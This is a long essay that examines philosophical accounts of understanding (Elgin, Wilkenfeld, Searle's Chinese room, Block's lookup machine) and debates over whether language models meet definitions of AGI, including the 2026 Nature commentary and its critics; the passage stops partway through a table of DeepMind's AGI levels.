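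Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding, unlike knowledge, does not always have to be of truths. She compares a simplified scientific law to a paint sample. The sample may differ slightly from the shade called jonquil yellow, but a customer can still learn from it what the shade is like. Similarly, the law can exhibit some feature of a real gas or circuit while misdescribing the rest.

Michael Strevens explains the same practice in a way that ties understanding more closely to truth. He thinks a good simplification shows which factors make no difference. The investigator can set the resistance of the wires to zero because it was too small to affect this fire, and what she then understands about the fire's causes is true. But the same simplification would mislead her if the fire had started in a thin, overloaded cable, where the wire's resistance produces the heat. Whichever of them is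 right, a fair test of understanding should check whether the person can tell when a false assumption is safe, rather than penalise every false assumption.

### Understanding as compression

The investigator remembers a formula and some facts about houses, and works out answers when she needs them, instead of memorising one for the phone charger, one for the circuit breaker and one for every other question. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that this is what understanding is. He notes that just before an exam, his students might be able to recite a proof of 20 or 30 steps that he could not, but he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. He also recalls a fellow student who memorised a whole proof and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

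Wilkenfeld borrows a measure from information theory called minimum description length. One describes data D by stating a hypothesis H about its pattern, plus whatever the hypothesis leaves open, and tries to minimize the total length, L(H) + L(D|H). For example, a sequence of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes 1,000 bits to write out. The rule "alternate, starting with 0" replaces nearly all of those bits. If the sequence contains three misprints, one also has to list their positions, at about 10 bits each.

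Wilkenfeld's definition says that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. They must also have some idea of which information is relevant. This explains why memorising a proof is not enough to understand it, but the definition seems too broad. A computer can shorten a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, which has nothing to do with understanding the proof. Wilkenfeld replies that people don't compress proofs in this way, and that his account is about people. That answers the objection for people, but the problem remains if the account is applied to machines, which may well find such shortcuts.

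Chen, Grimm and colleagues give a simpler example in *Machine understanding*. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements, and the other calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, the table program gets 83% of the answers right and the formula program only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. The table program understands falling objects better if understanding consists in performance on this test, but the formula program does if understanding consists in having the right internal structure, because the formula captures how distance depends on time.

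A wider test can reduce this disagreement. If the table has entries for 2 and 3 seconds but none in between, it gives no answer for 2.5 seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres. The two views still differ in principle, because the first equates understanding with success in new cases, while the second treats that success as only evidence of something inside the system. On the second view, a researcher might find better evidence by examining the system's internals.

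### A definition from AGI research

*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) proposes a definition meant to help engineers build and compare systems. The paper argues that any design for general intelligence must give the system the ability to deepen its own understanding, which is also central to Seth Herd's notion of active understanding. In the paper's definition, a phenomenon consists of elements and the relations between them. An agent understands the phenomenon to the extent that the agent's models cover those elements completely and represent the relevant ones accurately.

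The elements of a bicycle, for example, include the pedals, the toothed ring they turn, the chain, the smaller toothed sprocket on the back wheel and the wheel itself. If the ring has 48 teeth and the sprocket has 16, one turn of the pedals turns the wheel three times. If the wheel is 2.1 metres around, that moves the bicycle 6.3 metres. A model that leaves out the sprocket is incomplete, and one in which a larger sprocket makes the wheel turn faster is inaccurate.

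Thórisson and colleagues also distinguish relations within a phenomenon from its relations to other things. A courier who knows exactly how a bicycle behaves on wet roads but has no idea how the gears work understands only part of the subject, as does a mechanic who knows the gears but has never ridden in the rain.

They propose four tests and say that a thorough evaluation needs all of them. The first is prediction. If the chain moves to a sprocket with 24 teeth, the wheel will turn only twice for each turn of the pedals, and the bicycle will move 4.2 metres. Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, add that a prediction can run from effect to cause, so one could ask which sprocket is in use if the bicycle moves 4.2 metres for each turn of the pedals. Prediction is the crudest evidence of the four, because people can often predict correctly when they have merely noticed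 which positions of the gear lever go with which speeds.

The second test is achieving a goal, such as getting up a steep hill. This takes some knowledge of causes, since the rider has to choose the gear that makes pedalling easier. Riding also depends on legs and balance, so an effective plan is enough to pass, and a system without a body could produce one. Riders can still succeed through a trick, such as clicking the lever until the pedals feel light, so the third test is explaining why the larger sprocket helps.

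The last test is re-creating the phenomenon, which Thórisson and colleagues consider perhaps the strongest evidence. This requires a model detailed enough to reproduce the essential features, but not necessarily a physical copy. If it required a physical copy, as Bieger and Thórisson remark, nobody could understand the solar system. For a bicycle, it would be enough to draw one that would work. Someone who draws the chain running from the back wheel to the front wheel fails the test, even if they can explain the gears fluently, because the pedals wouldn't drive anything.

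The order of the tests makes sense for people and for the systems of 2016. For language models, the order is harder to justify than the requirement to use all four tests. A model's training text probably contained thousands of explanations of bicycle gears, so a good explanation of an ordinary bicycle is fairly weak evidence that the model understands one. A correct prediction about a strange bicycle that nobody has described before would be stronger evidence.

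Thórisson and colleagues also reported results from a system called AERA, which builds models of cause and effect from what it observes. After 20 hours of watching two people conduct television-style interviews, it took part in interviews with people. Four of its 73 utterances contained minor grammatical errors, and the researchers found no mistakes in its turn-taking, its gestures or its use of words such as "it" and "that". They claimed to have clearly demonstrated prediction and goal achievement, and to have partly demonstrated explanation and re-creation.

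### Degrees and thresholds

One of AERA's questions was whether making a plastic bottle or a glass bottle releases more greenhouse gas. The results are evidence that the system understood something about interviews, but the researchers did not test whether it understood greenhouse gases. Understanding is always of some subject, and a system can talk correctly about one subject while understanding only another.

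Understanding also comes in degrees on each of these accounts. A person can answer more or fewer what-if questions, have Hills's abilities to a greater or lesser extent, and rebuild more or less from what they remember. Thórisson and colleagues score each of their four tests from 0 to 1. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti propose five conditions for understanding something as well as anyone conceivably could, including accuracy, truth and intelligibility. They deny that making novel predictions is one of them, so philosophers and engineers don't fully agree on what counts as better understanding.

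A matter of degree can still have a threshold. Driving skill is continuous, but examiners pass some people and fail others. Where the threshold belongs depends on what the licence is for. Wilkenfeld says that he understands logic by the standards of a university course, but that a committee choosing between him and a resurrected Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians, might reasonably say that only Tarski really understands it. Likewise, the investigator understands the fire well enough to settle an insurance claim, but perhaps not to design a safer socket.

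Using several scales at once creates a further difficulty. One agent's model of a bicycle might include every part but get some of the relations between them wrong, while another's might be fully accurate about the gears but omit the brakes. Deciding which agent meets the threshold for understanding requires weighing completeness against accuracy. The theories of understanding don't determine the right weighting, because it depends on the task, such as repairing a gear or riding down a hill.

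This makes it harder to define AGI as a machine that understands. The definition would have to specify which subjects the machine must understand, and how well. If it specified only one subject, a narrow expert system might qualify. If it specified most of the subjects people understand, it would again require breadth, but with understanding rather than test scores as the standard of performance. It couldn't require a human-level machine to understand all of them, since no single person does.

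### Does understanding need experience?

None of the definitions so far mentions consciousness. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. He also used a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 to argue that no computation could produce human understanding. For any consistent set of mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose claims that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, and infers that their understanding can't consist in following such rules.

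The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they know that the rules are consistent, and they may have no way of knowing whether whatever rules their own brains follow are consistent. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that understanding isn't computation. It wouldn't show that understanding requires awareness, because Gödel's theorem isn't about awareness.

There are better reasons to connect understanding with consciousness. Chen and colleagues describe someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The comparison seems to deepen their understanding, and philosophers who think imagination is a conscious experience may conclude that an unconscious system would lack this deeper understanding. But the system could still answer every question about the relative sizes, so the example may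 show only that people need pictures to grasp large numbers. The case is stronger for subjects that are themselves experiences. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she probably means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if the girl knows what the word means.

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) argue that disagreement about consciousness lies behind the whole debate over whether language models understand. They imagine a chatbot called Z, which runs on ordinary hardware and performs only mathematical operations. Z excels on every language benchmark and will excel on any future test, but it seems to have no experience. They ask whether Z understands.

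Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that people who answer yes and people who answer no mean different things by "understanding". The first group means functional understanding, which is performing a task at least as well as a human expert. The second means conscious understanding, which also requires subjective experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky put John Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, in the second group. The two groups could agree about everything Z does and every detail of how it works and still give opposite answers, so more benchmarks would not bring them closer to agreement.

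The thought experiment works well against people who argue past each other in this way, but there are more than two positions. Someone might say that whether Z understands depends on how it produces its answers, and that a gigantic table of stored replies would not understand anything, even if it were conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that a finite table must eventually fail, since there are infinitely many possible texts and Z by definition never fails where people succeed. This is a fair answer for Z, but it doesn't help with real systems, which have passed only a finite number of tests, so what is going on inside them remains an open question.

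Their functional definition is also looser than most of the philosophers' accounts. It implies that a chess program that beats every human player understands chess, though the program may be unable to explain any of its moves and would fail most of Hills's list. Z, by contrast, could explain, answer what-if questions and handle new cases as well as any expert, so Hills would have little reason to deny that it understands why the house burned down. Penrose's side of the argument is most plausible when the thing to be understood is partly a feeling, such as what it was like for the child to lose the house.

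## Could a system do every task and understand nothing?

Goldstein and Stanovsky stipulate that the chatbot Z never fails a test. A real system would need some way to produce its results, and it is not obvious that it could do so without understanding anything. If understanding is necessary, any test broad enough to establish AGI would also test for understanding, and people who define AGI by task breadth would pick out the same machines as people who define it by understanding. If it isn't necessary, a machine might meet the usual definitions and still lack the understanding that critics care about.

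Sceptics disagree about this. John Searle held that a computer could give exactly the answers a person would give and still understand nothing, and he designed his argument so that no test result could count against it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, so no machine will ever match human general intelligence. Good test results do seem to count against that view, so the essay has to argue that recent audits of benchmarks weaken this evidence.

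### The Chinese room

In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. A rulebook tells him which Chinese characters to send back, based on the shapes of the ones he receives. The rules are so good that the people outside think a Chinese speaker is answering. Yet he understands no Chinese, and doesn't even know that he is being asked questions.

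Searle thought that a computer running a program is in the same position. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* quotes his verdict that the computer's symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". He later set the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A computer program is purely formal. It handles symbols by their shape and order, which is syntax.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something, which is semantics.
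3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Most critics attack step 3. Searle supports that step with the Chinese room, in which the man has all the syntax he needs but no semantics.

According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. The man is only one component, like the processor in a computer or a single cell in a brain, so he need not understand Chinese himself. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the characters mean.

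This answer is weaker than it looks. The man says no if someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, but if someone asks in Chinese, the rules he has memorised produce a fluent yes. Defenders of the systems reply never claimed that the English speaker understood, so his English answer doesn't refute them. The man's job is also hard to imagine properly. If the rulebook were a language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, and he did one multiplication for each number at a rate of one a second, he would need about 32,000 years to produce a single word. Our intuitions about what such a process could amount to aren't worth much. This doesn't show that the system understands Chinese, but it means the story gives little support to step 3.

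Defenders of the robot reply accept that symbols alone are not enough for understanding. They propose connecting the computer to cameras and motors, so that its symbol for an apple is linked to actual apples. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols, and that some of the symbols he sent out might move the robot's arm without his knowing it. Searle added that defenders of the reply concede his main point, because if understanding requires causal contact with the world, running a program isn't enough for it. He was right about that, but his opponents can agree that a program alone understands nothing and still think that a robot running one might understand.

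*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the argument in 1990 as the symbol-grounding problem. A system that defines its symbols only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

Nonzero argues that language models do more than sort words by shape, as a crude rulebook would. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates that place words with similar meanings close together. In a toy version with two numbers, for deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger. A model that also takes in images can recognise an apple through a phone's camera, which ties the word to the fruit.

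Searle had an answer to both points. The man could calculate these distances by hand without knowing what a tiger is, and the point about the camera repeats the robot reply, which Searle had already answered. But the comparison changes what we should imagine in the rulebook. In 1980 it was natural to picture rules that swapped one string of characters for another, with nothing in between that corresponded to deadliness or speed. If understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, what happens between the two strings matters more than whether the man feels he understands.

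### Octopuses and parrots

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied Searle's kind of reasoning to language models. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the castaways. It can manage small talk, but then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

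The octopus story has failed as a prediction about language models, since current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while developers train models on a large share of everything people have written. A defender can therefore give up the prediction and keep the principle that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone. But the octopus's failure was the evidence that it lacked understanding, so without that failure the story does little to support the principle.

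A year later, Bender and three colleagues gave the objection its best-known name by describing language models as "stochastic parrots". They meant that the models string pieces of language together according to how likely those pieces are to occur together, without reference to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the phrase as a warning against inferring understanding from fluent language alone.

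Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of 1966 shows why the warning is a good one. The program had about 200 lines and worked mainly by spotting keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately.

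Critics also use the phrase for a stronger claim. In a report for the University of California on the 2026 debate, Johnson describes this claim as the view that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. This can be tested, and Alan Turing suggested how in 1950. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing compared one version of his test to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner asks a follow-up question that the candidate can't have prepared for, like the one about the square root of 4.

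It is hard to say what counts as new. In the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), several readers argued that models only interpolate, filling the gaps between cases they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. Another reader replied that almost every new input counts as extrapolation when inputs can differ in very many ways. Suppose inputs vary independently in 1,000 respects, and in each respect a new input has a 99% chance of falling between the lowest and highest values in the training data. The chance that it does so in all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so by that standard models extrapolate nearly all the time.

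*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that models trained to reason in steps no longer fit the description of mere stochastic parrots. The strong claim is now false, because AI systems have settled open mathematical questions whose answers nobody had written down. A critic can still say the systems did this without any reference to meaning, but that is Searle's position, and it no longer predicts that they will fail at any task.

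### A machine that looks everything up

Block's own example, published in 1981, is simpler than the Chinese room and a stronger objection to the idea that behaviour is all that matters. He was arguing against a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He described a machine that has this capacity but, in his view, no intelligence.

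English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which the second person's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Its replies always make sense, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

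Block rules out one particular method, looking up replies that someone else has thought of. He compares it to playing two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, which produces brilliant games but no evidence of the player's own ability. If engineers instead built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, much as children's intelligence is their own although their parents helped produce it. Block also denies that an intelligent system has to work as people do. If Martians joined in our science and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds used quite different methods.

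Nobody could build Block's machine. With about 30 symbols (the letters, the space and a few punctuation marks), there are 30^1000, or roughly 10^1477, possible strings of 1,000 characters, which is less than a page of conversation. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if every atom could store a whole conversation, storing the full list would take the atoms of about 10^1397 universes.

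The machine could store only one reply to each thing the other person might type, but this doesn't help much. If that person types half of the characters, there are 30^500 cases, or about 10^739. If they also stick to ordinary English, which carries about one bit of information per character by Claude Shannon's estimate, there are about 2^500 cases, or 10^150, which is still far too many. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts words instead and gets 10^400 possible 100-word conversations from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

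Block's objection to the definition holds however long the list is. If a system could behave perfectly without intelligence, then intelligence isn't the same thing as the capacity to behave that way, even if nobody could build the system. But the example doesn't show that a machine of feasible size could behave perfectly without intelligence. Such a machine couldn't store all the answers, so it would have to work them out from something shorter, which is possible only if it exploits some structure in the subject.

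Choi uses this point to argue against the Chinese room. A Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rulebook that answers them all must contain a method for adding. No real speaker could answer them all either, since some numbers would take longer than a lifetime to read out, but the figures for short conversations support the same conclusion.

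Choi then proposes a measure called intelligence density, which is log N / C, where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length of its full description in bits. The times table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂(100)/700, or about 0.01. A table for numbers up to 100 has 10,000 entries of up to 14 bits, and its density is only about 0.0001. A program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers are. Suppose it takes up 5,000 bits and is used on numbers of 1,000 digits. There are about 10^2000 pairs of such numbers, so if each pair counts as one output, the program's density is roughly 6,600/5,000, or 1.3, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit, and has only memorised it if its density shrinks towards zero.

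Choi concludes that step 3 of Searle's argument is false wherever there is a definite right answer, but this goes too far. A short multiplication program would know multiplication on this definition, though it couldn't explain any of its steps or notice when someone had multiplied where they should have added. Choi does establish that a compact system that can give unlimited correct answers must have captured something about how the subject works. Searle could accept this and still deny that the system understands. Someone who thinks of understanding as a grasp of structure, or as compression, has much weaker grounds for denying it.

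There are still two ways for a feasible system to do well and understand little. It might exploit the wrong structure, such as habits in how examiners word their questions, and fail when those habits change. Or the test might be so much smaller than the subject that the system could memorise the answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that one reader brought up at Leiter Reports, has 2,500 questions, and a file with a page-long answer to each would fit easily on a phone. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes, which is enough to memorise many published benchmarks but far too little to store 10^150 replies.

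Block's table is therefore a real concern if AGI means scoring well on a known set of tests, because a system could do that with little understanding. The concern is remote if AGI means doing nearly any task that people bring to it, including tasks its developers never foresaw. It is hard to see how a system could do that without a good deal of the structural kind of understanding.

### The case for inferring intelligence from behaviour

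The philosophers had discussed imaginary machines, but *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in February 2026, argues that real ones already have it. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who wrote it, work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science between them. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and explain it as breadth across domains combined with strong performance within them.

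They judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge each other. In the passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they observe that nobody looks into another person's brain to check for understanding. We infer it from what people say and do, because it best explains their behaviour. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence builds up, and they see no reason to demand more of a machine.

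They sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson sets out. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers in San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human makes. The four concluded that the leading language models had reached the first two levels, and that this was enough to count as general intelligence, since we credit individual people with it on weaker evidence.

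The Turing-test level is the weakest part of the case. Rapaport distinguishes a friendly conversation with an ordinary person from aggressive probing by an expert who knows where such systems tend to fail. Weizenbaum's program did well in friendly conversations. The expert level is more convincing, but some of the evidence for it comes from fixed examinations, where a system may have memorised the answers.

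The article also answers ten objections. Besides the charge that models are stochastic parrots, these include:

- Models lack a model of the world. The reply is that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different.
- Models have no bodies. The reply is that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.
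- Models need far more examples than a child does. The reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year.
- Models state falsehoods with confidence. The reply is that people also have false memories and biases.
- Models don't set their own goals. The reply is that an oracle which only answered questions could still be intelligent, a claim that critics who tie intelligence to agency reject.

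The reply about world models bears most directly on understanding, because it uses the what-if test that Grimm takes from Woodward. Ali Hasan noted in a comment at Daily Nous that this reply also conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, which the article doesn't address. The reply about bodies raises a problem for the article's definition of general intelligence. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric to require some of those things, such as moving about.

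An obvious response is to count only cognitive tasks. But Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the article never defines "cognitive", and that if it means "requiring intelligence", the definition is circular.

### What the replies add

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied at Daily Nous that how a system produces its answers is part of the evidence, because a good inference to the best explanation uses everything we know. When a person answers well, we know that the answer came from a human brain and wasn't read from a phone, whereas when a computer does, we know that a large team of engineers built it to answer well. Similarly, a quick look is enough to identify fruit in a shop, unless we learn that people have spent years making imitation fruit.

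Probability theory shows why he is right. A correct answer multiplies the odds that someone understands by the chance that they would answer correctly if they understood, divided by the chance that they would if they didn't. Suppose a student who understands the proof about square roots answers the follow-up question correctly 90% of the time, and one who has only memorised the proof does so 10% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds by 9. For a model whose training text discussed that question many times, the chance of a correct answer without understanding might be 80%. The same answer would then multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

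But if the examiner makes up a question unlike anything on the internet, the model too is less likely to succeed without understanding, so its correct answer is nearly as strong evidence of understanding as the student's. Maudlin's point therefore justifies discounting only some of the evidence.

Maudlin goes further. When another reader asked whether good enough performance alone could ever convince him, he said no and cited the look-up table. He called its impossible size "beside the point", and said language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be bigger than the universe. The table's size is irrelevant to defining intelligence, but it matters a great deal when we ask what best explains the behaviour of a machine that exists, because it rules out a look-up table as the explanation. And language models prove Maudlin's claim only if we already know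 that they are unintelligent.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci raised a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in Nature in April 2026. He argues that only the human mind is a black box. In his view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but we can explain what language models do by saying that developers optimised them statistically to predict the next piece of text. To establish that a model is intelligent, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. In a longer Italian version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci adds that nobody has yet supplied such a proof, though he doesn't think it impossible in principle.

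This is the weakest of the replies. Some mechanism accounts for everything a working machine does, so no machine could pass Vannacci's test without something like a miracle. The test would also wrongly imply that if neuroscientists one day explained everything a brain does, they would have shown that its owner was never intelligent.

Vannacci and Sambrotta both argue from training, and both assume that a description of how a system learned settles what it learned. Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers' findings about a model's internal workings are better evidence of what it learned than a description of its training.

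In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another letter to Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that similar outputs can come from different processes. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons had the concept of a person. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to judge how reliable news sources were. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

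This experiment is useful because it tests for a difference in behaviour that reveals a difference in process. It shows that matching verdicts on a list of news sources are poor evidence of matching judgement. It doesn't show that the models understand nothing about news, since Block's Martians also reach our conclusions by a different process. A difference in process counts against understanding only when it is of the wrong kind, such as looking up replies or ignoring the strength of the evidence.

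Quattrociocchi and colleagues also complain that the commentary weakened the original meaning of AGI, which they take to be flexible competence in new situations. The history is more mixed, since Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people in their work.

Their case rested partly on what models could not do in early 2026, and some of this is out of date:

- They said that models struggled with long tasks. The evaluation group METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), reported that public models complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.
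- They said that AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems were merely obscure. That was a fair description in February, but an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture in May, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November.
- They cited forecasts of modest economic effects. This premise has held up better. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".
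- They said that models lacked persistent goals. Agents now keep to a goal for many hours, but people still usually choose the goal.

The commentary is also dated. It placed revolutionary discoveries at a level that models had not then reached, and mathematical results from 2026 are strong evidence that models have now begun to reach it. These results weaken the parts of the sceptical case that involve predictions. They do not affect Searle's or Vannacci's arguments, and some people would count that as a fault in the arguments.

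### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro criticizes a pattern in how people judge intelligence. Someone is already sure that a certain kind of being can't be intelligent, sees it do something that would normally count as intelligent, and calls the performance imitation to avoid changing their mind. Gilestro finds this pattern in the eighteenth-century reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston, and in the study of animals.

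In one experiment he describes, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move a more distant one. The bees had evidently learned more than a sequence of movements, yet sceptics went on explaining insect behaviour as reflex.

Gilestro offers seven tests for spotting the trap. He thinks that failing any one of these three is enough to convict a position:

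- Its defenders can't say what evidence would change their minds.
- It says that the system lacks some quality which nobody could observe.
- Its conclusion follows from what the system is, whatever the system does.

The other four are signs that matter only when they form a pattern: applying a stricter standard to machines than to people, changing the criteria after a machine has met them, dismissing a performance because of the mechanism behind it, and treating training as disqualifying when nobody treats a human education that way. He asks sceptics what a system would have to do before they stopped calling it mimicry. Their answer must describe a test that someone could run, that applies equally to people and animals, and that is fixed before the results come in.

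The Catholic philosopher Edward Feser denies that whether a system understands is a question about the best explanation of its behavior. He compares AI to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however good the trick, because we know the magician uses ordinary methods. Likewise, he argues, programs can only simulate intelligence because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. Feser would probably accept that no test result could change his mind and reply that a conceptual truth doesn't need testing. But then his argument has to be sound, and it seems to rule out understanding in brains too, since brain cells also respond only to the physical and chemical properties of the signals they receive. Feser can avoid this problem because he believes that the human intellect isn't material, but people who don't share that belief need another reason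 to accept his conclusion about AI.

Among the other replies, Vannacci's demands behaviour that no mechanism could explain, so it offers no test that someone could run. Maudlin's passes in part, since evidence that a machine works in a suitably similar way to us could change his mind, but he doesn't say how similar it would have to be. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do best because they named abilities they thought were missing, such as coping with long tasks and unfamiliar problems, and others could check for them. Now that models have acquired several of these abilities, Quattrociocchi and colleagues ought to revise their view somewhat.

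Gilestro acknowledges that his charge doesn't apply to every objection about mechanism. Opening Block's machine would reveal a list of prepared replies, and that observable fact is an excellent reason to deny that the machine is intelligent. He also accepts doubts about grounding, agency, bodies and the quality of benchmarks, as long as the doubter says what would settle them. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks should likewise be able to say which failures would make them withdraw their claim, and they can't excuse every failure by saying that everyone makes mistakes.

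Searle's argument fails Gilestro's test by design. Neither a program's behaviour nor anything found inside it would count as evidence that it understands, because the man in the room could carry out the same steps by hand. Searle did allow that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could understand, but he couldn't say which powers those are. If AGI required understanding in his sense, engineers wouldn't know what to build, and nobody could tell whether they had built it.

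## How do definitions based on breadth of tasks draw the line?

The best-known definitions of AGI describe what a machine can do, which avoids having to check whether it understands in Searle's sense. Each definition still has to specify which tasks count, how well a machine must do them and which people to compare it with. The definitions differ enough on these points that the same machine could meet one and fail another.

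### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the 2023 Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues credit this definition with leaving open how the machine does the work and with giving evaluators a possible yardstick in economic value.

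Whether a system meets this definition can depend on whether "most" is measured in jobs or in wages. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms every clerk but no engineer can do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only $1.8 million of the $5.8 million in wages, or 31%.

The kinds of work that are valuable also change over time. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, so a fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters might have outperformed people at most valuable work, but nobody would call tractors generally intelligent. When machines take over a kind of work, its price usually falls, and the work people still do better becomes a larger share of the economy. A system could therefore do most of the work of 2018 and still not meet the definition when someone tests it in a later year.

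Morris and colleagues raise other problems. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value, although they can show up indirectly in book sales or a manager's success. The definition's wording also suggests that a system must be deployed to count as AGI, but legal or social obstacles may prevent a capable system from being deployed. Whether physical work counts is unclear, though Morris and colleagues suspect it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

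In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. He judged in early 2026 that this was clearly not yet true. But "almost any" is a stricter standard than "most", so someone could accept all his evidence and still reject his conclusion.

Profit would be a worse measure of AGI than breadth of tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once treated AGI as AI that could earn $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions in economic value.

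### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it performs that well. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level or better on most cognitive tasks. The examples below are theirs, from September 2023.

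| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none required | calculator software | people doing small online tasks for a program |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
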